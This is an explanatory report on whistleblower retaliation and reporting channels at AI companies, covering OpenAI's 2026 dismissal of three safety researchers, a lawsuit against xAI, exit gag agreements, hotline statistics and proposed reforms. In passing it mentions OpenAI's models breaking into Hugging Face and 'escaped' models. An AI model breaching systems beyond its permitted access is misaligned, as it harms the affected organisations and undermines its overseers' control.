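Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so the dispute is usually about whether the stated reason explains the decision. The researcher was dismissed four weeks after the email, which looks suspicious. It would look less suspicious if the security team had opened its inquiry into her account a week before she reported. Careful lawyers on both sides therefore begin by establishing whether the report or the inquiry came first.

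The court would also look at how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. If two colleagues had sent files to their private accounts and received only a reminder about the rules, the company would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed her even if she had not reported. If it had dismissed both of them, her claim would be much weaker. The comparison is fair only if the files were similarly sensitive, since a test log about dangerous viruses is more sensitive than a staff rota.

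Changing the stated reason for a dismissal often hurts the employer more than giving a weak one. Suppose the company cites the private account at the exit meeting, poor performance in its reply to her lawyer, and a reorganisation in court. A jury may conclude that none of these was the real reason. Companies sometimes discover more as they investigate, and they can protect themselves by recording what they knew on the day they decided.

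A good performance review in March is hard to reconcile with a dismissal for incompetence in May, but a written warning issued before the report supports the company's stated reason.

### When the accusation is leaking

An AI company has valuable secrets, some of which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It may dismiss an employee who leaks them, and she cannot protect herself from dismissal by filing a report afterward.

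But a company can also use an accusation of leaking as a pretext for punishing an employee who reported misconduct. Safety researchers talk to outside specialists as part of their work, so an investigator who reads enough of their messages will probably find something that broke a rule. The company can decline to describe the leak because the details are secret, and the employee may be unable to defend herself in public without revealing them. This makes the accusation hard for outsiders to judge, as it was when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak.

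Under section 1102.6, a company can lose even if it is right about the leak. The court would ask whether the company would have dismissed the researcher for mishandling the test results had she never complained about the skipped test. A company also cannot justify a dismissal with misconduct it discovers only afterwards. The Supreme Court held this in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case in which the employee admitted copying confidential papers, though the Court said such misconduct can reduce what the employee recovers.

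The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected legal violation. The act does not mention journalists or independent safety researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, when OpenAI asked it to examine the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

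The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni were in touch with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposed agreement with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing a draft. METR had also hired Greenblatt to help with the breach, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

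On September 1, The Information published a story about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

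California generally bars employers from demanding an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A leak investigation could fit the exception. Searching the employee's phone could also expose messages to a lawyer, a regulator or the company's own anonymous hotline. An outside examiner who searched only for agreed names and dates would protect those messages better than a security officer scrolling through the phone.

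#### What the three say

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that Forlini quotes.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any and calls the reason a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Korbak told the Journal that using them is a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

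Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it almost a year earlier. Korbak and colleagues explain in their joint letter that her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. They say that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

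All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. They mention a staff rumour about a "shared board-level memo" and say that nobody at OpenAI put that allegation to them.

#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI said on October 9 that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

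OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the mailbox in itself. It is still unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. Wang may have read more than she admits, or passed something on, but OpenAI has not publicly accused her of either.

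#### The letters

On October 8, the researchers published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

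OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the recommendations. Their reply covers the policy questions, but the committee is better placed to judge the dismissals because its members are not the managers who made them. It could ask for the investigators' file and hear from the three in private.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on October 29. Constantin reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13. No answer was public by December 5. OpenAI may have answered privately or late, since it responded to an earlier letter from Casar about the Hugging Face breach, and his office published that response. The Democrats described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers"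 fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". This goes further than the researchers' own account, since they say they shared nothing confidential.

#### Where the accounts differ

| Issue | Common ground | In dispute | Records that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Korbak used it to write to Greenblatt; some chats deleted themselves | Whether a clear rule forbade it, and whether others did the same | The messaging policy in force in August; past cases |
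| Secrets | Balesni shared a draft proposal with Greenblatt | Whether the draft, or anything else, contained confidential details | The draft; OpenAI's authorisation; any messages the investigators copied |
| The mailbox | Wang could still open an executive's email | How often she did so, and what she did with it | Access logs; her requests to IT; her message to the executive |
| Motive | All three had pressed OpenAI on safety, and OpenAI knew | Whether that contributed to the decision | The investigators' report; messages between the people who decided; what happened to the others they questioned |

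OpenAI has some points in its favour. A real leak preceded the investigation, and the company questioned people other than the three. It had also tolerated blunt criticism. In a public post quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the same statement on slowing AI development as Wang, and as far as anyone knows, most of them still have their jobs.

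The researchers' account is easier to check because it contains dates, requests and named contacts, while OpenAI has never described any act of disclosure. If the researchers are right that nobody gave them written reasons or raised the board memo, they could not answer the case against them. That would be a serious fault in the process even if the investigators had found good evidence, but it would not prove retaliation.

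In court, the researchers might first struggle to show that they had made a protected report. METR and Redwood are not public authorities and have no authority over OpenAI's staff, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a disclosure to them as such. The three would have to rely on what they said inside the company. Korbak had objected that METR would get too little access, and Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and an executive. These were safety concerns, but a court might not accept that either man was reporting a breach of the law or a specific catastrophic danger. A safety researcher who works closely with an outside evaluator, just as the company asks, can therefore have less legal protection than one who calls the attorney general.

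### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI until September 2025, has sued xAI and SpaceX. The only detailed account so far is his own, in the complaint his lawyers filed in Santa Clara County on June 9, 2026 (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026)). He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and was promoted that December. From then on, he says, he repeatedly told Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and an xAI co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company was doing too little to make its chatbot, Grok, safe. He says he warned that Grok might help people build bombs or biological weapons and that it treated racial groups differently.

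In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Kim kept working on Grok's biases and planned to present his findings to xAI's leaders in the week of September 15. Ba dismissed him at a meeting on September 15. Kim alleges that Ba made several false accusations at the meeting and then withdrew them.

He also alleges that Ba called AI safety useless, and misdescribed a model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European law required, until Elon Musk intervened. Musk appears in the complaint as someone who wanted proper testing and whose instructions Ba ignored. Ba has since left xAI and returned to academia, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*

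If Kim's dates are right, he should fairly easily meet several steps of the retaliation test. The man who dismissed him had heard the complaints, and the July warnings fall within the 90-day period in section 98.6, under which Kim is also suing. A calendar invitation for the presentation would support his account of the timing. His performance reviews and any notes from the meeting would show whether xAI had a reason for dismissing him that it did not withdraw.

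The first step may again be the hardest for him. SB 53 was not yet in force, so showing that he warned of a danger is not enough. He argues that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking laws on weapons, consumer protection and internet services. xAI could reply that he was arguing about how to train a model, as engineers do every day, and that Ba had tolerated his criticism for nine months before dismissing him.

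xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to a request for comment in June, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), and no ruling had become public by early December. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded. Hendrycks would be an important witness because he heard the warnings first-hand, but xAI's lawyers would certainly raise that connection.

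Kim says he also lost equity when xAI dismissed him. The employment firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw explains in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* that an employee can claim forfeited equity as damages. At a company whose value has risen steeply, that equity could be worth far more than the lost salary.

### Buying silence at the exit

A company can keep an employee quiet without punishing her for a report, by asking her to promise silence when she leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that they had promised not to. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

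The news site Vox revealed the terms that month. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to carry out the threat. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do. The threat could still pressure employees to sign even if OpenAI never acted on it, because they could not know that the company would back down.

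OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024 it told five senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee (NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*). Even a mutual agreement can keep a warning from the public, and the company gives up little by promising not to criticise one engineer.

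Whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC. They alleged that its agreements required staff to ask permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up their right to a whistleblower award. Either term could violate Rule 21F-17, which protects reports to the SEC. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained their letter to the SEC's chair and wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling lawful disclosures (Grassley (2024)). No SEC penalty over the complaint has become public.

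In June 2024, a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter to AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted that about half of them withheld their names. The letter asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The second request is hard for a company to accept because the employee would decide for herself whether the other routes had failed. That request would be more reasonable if the company had first given her a way to report to an independent person and a deadline for an answer.

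Anthropic had a milder version of the practice. It put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and began removing them on June 1, 2024. A co-founder, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged this publicly that summer, after outsiders had begun asking about it. He said the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns and had never tied them to vested equity. An employee who turned down the terms therefore lost only severance pay that she had not yet earned.

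McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose having signed. A former employee replied that his had clearly forbidden him to mention it. Anthropic then said that everyone was free to disclose these agreements, whatever they had signed, and released that employee from his. Such terms are common in start-ups' standard severance letters, so they do not show that Anthropic meant to hide anything about safety. But its correction was incomplete at first, and former staff had to ask for the rest.

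### What a company can do before and after

The most useful safeguard is a review before the company dismisses or demotes anyone who has made a report in the past year. The reviewer should be outside the employee's chain of command and have the power to stop the decision. The reviewer can apply the court's test of whether the company would do the same to an employee who had never reported anything. If the employee works on safety, the reviewer should tell the board's safety committee before the decision takes effect.

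Reviewing the dismissal of an employee who reported misconduct has drawbacks. Compliance may have to reveal who made a confidential report in order to protect that person, so it should check the names itself and tell the reviewer no more than necessary. The review does not protect anonymous reporters unless the company reviews every dismissal on a small team. Some employees may also file a report because they expect to lose their jobs. A review that takes a week or two would not save their jobs if the company has good evidence for dismissing them, and the company can suspend them on full pay in the meantime if it fears that secrets are at risk.

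The company should then give the employee its reasons in writing, including the act, the date and the rule, and hear her answer before it decides. American employers avoid this because an at-will employee has no right to reasons and her lawyer may use them. But the company may later need clear and convincing evidence, which is harder to provide without a written record. It can describe a leak without repeating the secret. If Balesni had leaked a document, for example, the company could have written, "On August 12 you sent a document marked confidential to a person outside the company," and he would have known what to answer.

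Staff who work with outside evaluators need rules in advance. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. With a list like that, a researcher knows what she may share. The list should also state which messaging systems are approved, who can authorise an exception, and what happens after an honest mistake. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation. If so, OpenAI should at least have warned them before treating their use of a messaging app as a breach of trust.

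OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Under one of them, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, but it does not establish what employees can safely say to Apollo. Any rules on this should also state that they do not restrict reports to regulators or to an employee's own lawyer.

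Retaliation can be a smaller bonus or a duller project long after the investigation ends. OpenAI checks on some reporters 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, which would be too early to catch an annual pay round. Compliance could check again after six months and after a year, comparing the person's pay, new equity, duties and performance ratings with those of colleagues in similar jobs. For a researcher, it should also check whether she has kept her computing budget and her access to the newest models, because she can hardly do her work without them. The company should compare the records even if the person says everything is fine, because someone who fears retaliation may not want to complain again.

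## Checking whether a channel works

Following up on people who reported shows how the company treated them, but it leaves out everyone who saw something wrong and kept quiet. Published policies and outside ratings of them don't help much either. The Future of Life Institute grades mostly what companies promise, and AIWI rates only how openly they publish those promises. Directors need figures on how staff use the channel and a way to hear from the people who avoid it.

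### Six figures for the board

The largest set of benchmarks comes from NAVEX, the company that runs Anthropic's hotline. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in presenting heavy use of them as a good sign. Retail and health care are the two largest industries in the data, and 82% of the reports came from North America.

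For most measures, NAVEX calculates a figure for each organisation and then takes the median. The retaliation figures below are instead shares of all reports.

| Figure | How to calculate it | NAVEX benchmark, 2025 | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports per 100 employees | All reports, divided by average headcount, times 100 | 1.65 | Complaints that managers never logged |
| Share made anonymously | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | 55% | Why people withheld their names |
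| Share substantiated | Substantiated reports divided by those with a finding either way | 44% | Cases closed for lack of information |
| Days to close | Days from the report to the end of the case | 28 | Whether the answer came in time |
| Retaliation claims | Reports alleging retaliation divided by all reports | 1.2%, of which 16% substantiated | People too frightened to complain twice |
| Silent witnesses | Staff who saw wrongdoing and told nobody, divided by all who saw it | None; needs a survey | Wrongdoing that nobody recognised |

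A high share of anonymous reports is normal, and Safecall (2026), another hotline company, puts it at 56%. A sudden rise in one department would be more worrying than a high share across the company. Organisations in the NAVEX data substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. This gap doesn't mean that anonymous reporters are less honest, because investigators can ask a named person for more evidence, while only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing.

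The substantiation rate is easy to inflate because it leaves out reports closed without a finding. Suppose a company receives 20 reports, substantiates four, rejects four and closes 12 for lack of information. Its rate is 50%, above the benchmark, although it reached a finding in only eight cases. Directors should ask how many reports the company substantiated, rejected and closed for lack of information.

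Organizations everywhere substantiate only a small share of retaliation claims. Some claims are mistaken, and others are true but hard to prove. Investigators may also hesitate to find that a manager they work with retaliated against someone. Someone outside the company could review a sample of the rejected claims to see which explanation fits.

None of these figures suits safety concerns very well. If a researcher thinks two days of biological-weapons testing is too little, there may be no allegation to substantiate. The median of 28 days is no use to someone who finds a missing test 11 days before a release. For safety concerns, the board should count how many reached a qualified person outside the project, how many got a reasoned answer before the decision, and how many changed it. If concerns never change a decision, they may be weak or they may be ignored, so directors should read a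 few of the answers themselves.

### Why few reports are hard to interpret

If each incident leads to at most one report, the number of reports a company counts is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that somebody notices, the share of noticed incidents that somebody reports, and the share of reports that the company records.

Two companies of the same size could each record ten reports, even if staff noticed 12 incidents at the first and 100 at the second. The second company would have far more wrongdoing and far less trust. If its directors fixed the channel, reports would rise sharply while wrongdoing stayed the same or fell.

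Silence is common enough to be a practical problem. In 2016 the co-chairs of a task force at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reported that roughly three in four people harassed at work never told a supervisor, manager or union representative.

Some executives nevertheless want the number of reports to be zero. Accounting scholars Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch heard this goal from compliance officers at many companies. In NAVEX's *Research whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, they point out that a company can easily reach it by not telling staff about the channel or by making them uncomfortable using it. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to do both. A bonus for a high count would be no better, since managers could log every minor complaint.

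### Hotline use and later lawsuits

The best evidence that more reports can be a good sign comes from Stubben and Welch (2020). In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, they analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They compared how actively staff used each system, measured by the number of reports and the detail in them, with the lawsuits and government fines that followed.

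Companies that used their internal reporting systems more faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and fines. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one with more use than five in six others, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to get ahead of problems. This is plausible, because a company that hears about a bullying manager early can act before his victims hire lawyers. But the study did not assign hotlines or encouragement to companies at random. Good managers might both welcome reports and treat people well enough to avoid lawsuits, in which case the reports themselves would explain little of the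 difference in lawsuits. The companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, which statistical controls can allow for, but managers' decency is much harder to measure.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that the data came from NAVEX. Every company in the study had therefore already bought a hotline, so the study compares heavy users with light users and cannot show what happens when a company first installs one. Using NAVEX's data doesn't make the result wrong, and it is hard to see who else could have supplied so many records.

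Young AI companies differ from this sample. Most are private, many have doubled their staff within a year or two, and they have little history of lawsuits to compare. A sudden rise in reports at such a company might mean that employees trust the channel more, or that the company recently hired a bad manager. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a company handles safety concerns well, because a badly tested model may injure nobody for years and then injure many people at once.

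To test whether explaining the channel in person helps, a company could do so for half its teams, chosen at random, and for the rest six months later. With only a few dozen reports a year, the difference in the number of reports between the two groups would probably be too small to detect. It would be much easier to measure the difference in how many people could name the channel and said they would use it.

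### Tips about fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, asks its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 frauds by people inside organisations, in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Tips from employees therefore uncovered about 24% of the frauds.

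Almost a third of the tips came from customers and suppliers. This supports opening the channel to outsiders, who at an AI company might include contract testers and business customers. Among people who used a formal reporting mechanism, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% the telephone, so a board that sees only hotline calls will miss most of the tips.

The examiners volunteered these cases, so the survey covers only frauds that someone found. It shows how those frauds came to light, but not what share of all fraud a channel catches. A typical case had run for 12 months before anyone detected it. The accountant who found free trials booked as signed revenue is in a position like that of many ACFE informants. The researcher's position is different because auditors have a century of practice in finding false accounts and far less in judging tests of AI models. She may be the only safeguard,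 or one of several colleagues who can see the same test results.

### What award winners did first

When the SEC began paying whistleblowers, many companies feared that staff would skip internal channels to collect the money. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, collected relevant figures that the SEC published for several years in its annual reports. From 2014 to 2020, about 80% to 85% of the insiders who won awards had raised the problem at work first, and in 2021 the share was just over 75%.

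In some years, including 2021, the figure also counted insiders who had told nobody at the company but understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb calculated that about 16 of roughly 65 insiders in 2021 had gone to the SEC without reporting internally or understanding that those staff already knew. The firm suggested that remote work had weakened ties between staff and compliance teams, but one year and 16 people are weak evidence for that.

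The SEC dropped the figure in its 2022 report and gave no reason. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 48 award recipients but does not give the number who had reported internally, so the newest figure is five years old.

These numbers suggest that most insiders who won awards gave their employers a chance to respond, and AIWI found the same in six named cases from AI and technology companies. But the numbers don't measure how often internal channels fail. If a company fixes a problem after an internal report, the employee usually has no reason to go to the SEC, and the case never enters the statistics. Award winners are also unusual because their information led to large penalties. They had a reason to mention using an internal system when they applied, since taking part in one can increase an award.

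### Harassment procedures and women managers

Evidence on harassment is less encouraging. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev studied 805 US companies over the 32 years to 2002. They could not observe harassment directly, but they reasoned that women often leave after being harassed, so a programme that reduced harassment should increase the share of managers who were women. They compared that share before and after each company introduced a programme, while allowing for other changes.

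The share of women managers fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures for harassment, and also after they gave ordinary employees training that listed forbidden behaviour. It rose after companies trained managers to notice trouble and step in. The effects varied between groups of women and depended on how many women were already in management.

Dobbin and Kalev explain the result for grievance procedures by citing surveys in which complainants often reported retaliation and were seldom satisfied with the outcome. A woman who faces retaliation after using a procedure may leave, and so may colleagues who saw it happen. The timing is consistent with this explanation, and following the same companies for decades is a stronger design than comparing different companies in a single year. But a company might have introduced a procedure in response to a harassment scandal, and women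 might have left because of the scandal. The number of women managers also depends on hiring, promotion and childcare.

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Stubben and Welch measured how heavily staff used existing systems and how much lawsuits cost the company. Dobbin and Kalev measured what happened to women's careers after a company introduced a procedure, whether or not anyone trusted it. If complainants left quietly instead of suing, a company's lawsuit costs could fall while women's careers there got worse.

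Besides the six figures, directors should therefore check what share of complainants still work at the company a year later, compared with colleagues in similar jobs. Closing a case in 28 days is not much of a success if the engineer who reported her team lead has since left and he has been promoted.

Workplaces have changed since 2002, and few of the companies in the study resembled an AI laboratory. But the warning still seems relevant to AI start-ups that copy a standard grievance procedure into a handbook when nearly all the managers who will hear complaints are men.

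### What AI companies and their staff disclose

AI companies publish almost nothing that would let outsiders calculate these figures. In July 2025, AIWI said in *Call on AI Companies* that no major AI company published outcome data or measures of effectiveness. None of the developers compared earlier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) is known to have started since. Microsoft's yearly statistics are little help because they cover a very large company where most employees do not build AI models.

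A young company may reasonably hesitate to publish the number and outcomes of its harassment reports. If it had three last year, those details could identify the people involved. It could instead publish a three-year total, or give the details only to its directors. Publishing how many days it takes to acknowledge a report doesn't carry this risk.

Staff surveys are just as scarce. AIWI's interviews with insiders suggested that many distrust their company's system, but AIWI does not say how it found the interviewees. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience, so the interviews show that distrust exists but not how common it is.

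AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of a leading AI laboratory can take part, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Because participants volunteer, the answers will have some of the same bias, and a low response could mean either that contented staff ignored the survey or that frightened staff avoided it. AIWI has said it will not compare or rank companies, which should reassure participants and their employers but means that a board will have to survey its own staff.

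### Six reports from 3,000 people

Suppose an AI company had an average of 3,000 employees last year and its channel received six reports. That is 0.2 reports per 100 employees. At the NAVEX median of 1.65 per 100, the channel would have received about 50.

The right comparison depends on what the company counts. Organisations that record only web and hotline reports have a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, which would give 32. Those that also record emails, letters and conversations with managers have a median of 2.36, which would give 71. Larger employers tend to have lower rates than small ones, nearer one per 100, so about 30 may be fairer than 50. NAVEX (2025) also found a lower rate for organisations based in Europe, 0.67 in 2024, which would give 20.

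Six reports is low by any of these standards. The middle 80% of organisations in the NAVEX data had between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, and even 0.3 would mean nine reports. If reports were independent of each other, a company expecting nine would get six or fewer by chance about one year in five, but chance is very unlikely to explain six reports when 32 were expected.

NAVEX also leaves out every organisation with fewer than ten reports in the year. This company and others like it would therefore be missing from the data, so the benchmark makes quiet channels look rarer than they are. With six reports, the other percentages mean very little, because one more substantiated case could move the substantiation rate by 17 points.

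The low number has at least six possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What else the board would find | Best check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There was little wrongdoing | Few staff say they saw any | Anonymous survey |
| The company recorded reports elsewhere, or nowhere | Complaints in HR files and managers' inboxes | A recount by internal audit |
| Staff do not know the channel | New employees cannot name it | Survey answers sorted by start date |
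| Staff fear the channel or think it useless | People knew the channel, saw wrongdoing and told nobody | Survey, plus interviews with people who left |
| Staff took their complaints outside | Lawsuits, agency complaints or press reports | A review of outside complaints |
| Staff raise problems openly and settle them | Objections in meeting notes, with answers | A sample of past decisions |

The recount should come first because it takes little work and might answer the question within two weeks. An auditor would search HR cases, legal files and messages to executives for anything that met the company's own definition of a report. If the search found 40 complaints, the main fault would be in the records, although the board would still need to know how managers had handled the complaints.

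If five of the six reports concern expenses, staff may think the hotline is only for fraud. In the NAVEX data, organisations that receive very few reports get an unusually large share about accounting and a small share about conduct at work.

The survey should ask what employees have experienced, since a question such as "Do you trust the channel?" invites a polite answer. It could ask whether they saw harassment, fraud, a broken safety rule or a serious unaddressed danger in the past 12 months, whom they told and what happened next, or why they told nobody. An outside organisation should run the survey, include contractors and people who left recently, and withhold results for any group smaller than about ten.

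Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 employees answer the survey. If 18 of them saw something serious and 15 told somebody, six formal reports is a plausible number, especially if several people saw the same incident. If 180 saw something, 110 told a manager or HR and 70 told nobody, then managers are not passing reports on and many people are keeping quiet. The company could use the reasons those 70 give to decide whether to advertise the channel or change who runs it.

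The 1,200 who did not answer might include the most frightened people. The board can compare response rates between teams, and if only a fifth of one team responded, it should find out why before assuming nothing happened there.

A survey can still miss a rare danger that only a few people understand, so the company should also work backwards from known incidents. For each escaped model, resignation in protest or legal settlement, an auditor would find out who noticed the problem first, whom they told, and whether the warning was logged. OpenAI could do this with the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring months before its models broke into Hugging Face. If Compliance never logged those emails, OpenAI's count of safety concerns for the spring was too low.

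Finally, the audit committee could test the hotline by having an outsider file an invented report that names no real person. The outsider would note who replied, how quickly, and whether the reply made sense. The committee should tell the head of Compliance afterwards, and should not run these tests so often that investigators start to wonder whether a real report is another test.

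## Reforms proposed for companies and for the law

An audit can show directors that a reporting channel is failing, but they then have to decide how to fix it. Employees, campaigners and legislators have proposed reforms since 2024. Some would remove executives' control over reports, and others would protect more of the people who make them.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees made their best-known demands in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its 13 signatories were current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

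| Principle | Adopted by December 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no threats to vested equity | Mostly, at OpenAI and Anthropic, though OpenAI kept an exception for mutual agreements |
| An anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly. OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous hotlines, but no leading developer is known to offer the independent body |
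| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Disputed, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed | No leading developer is known to have accepted it |

In return, the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous reporting process, staff should try it before going public. Under the fourth principle, employees would still judge for themselves when the other routes had failed.

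The EU's whistleblower directive protects a person who goes public about a breach of the law if she has already reported it to an authority and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed. It also protects her if she goes public without reporting first because she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent danger to the public. A company could adopt a version of the first rule by promising not to punish anyone who goes public after it misses its own deadline for responding to their report. It could still forbid them to publish model weights or instructions for making a weapon, since no warning needs to contain these.

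### Taking reports out of management's hands

The independent body in the second principle could take two forms. In one, the company pays an outside organisation to read and classify each report, send it to someone who can act, and keep a dated copy. A hotline firm only collects reports, whereas this arrangement would make it harder for an executive to lose or misclassify one. If the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring had written to the outside organisation, it could have forwarded their warning to the board's safety committee.

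The other form is an ombudsperson, who listens in confidence, explains the options and usually does not investigate. Universities and some large companies have one. This suits an employee who is not yet sure she wants to report anything. However, California law may not protect a report to an ombudsperson, because the ombudsperson normally has neither authority over the employee nor the power to investigate. American courts have also mostly refused to treat these conversations as privileged. The ombudsperson should explain both points at the first meeting and offer to help write a formal report.

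An intake body can choose who should receive a report once it knows that somebody says a promised test is missing and that the release is 11 days away. Companies object that outsiders will misjudge technical disputes and may leak secrets, but the intake body doesn't have to decide whether a test was adequate.

A direct line to independent directors would address a different failure, the board's dependence on executives for information. Anthropic could also extend the line to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024, an outside critic of the company suggested that the Trust have an independent-minded liaison among the staff who understands AI safety and preferably works for the Trust. The liaison would tell the trustees things that the chief executive and the board had not.

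The Trust would be a poor place to send most reports first, because it would have to pass a complaint about a manager back to the company. It would be more useful if the directors had received a serious warning and done nothing, since the trustees can replace most of them. Anthropic could therefore open the line to the Trust for reports that the board has not answered within, say, two weeks. At OpenAI, an equivalent line to the Foundation would add less, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

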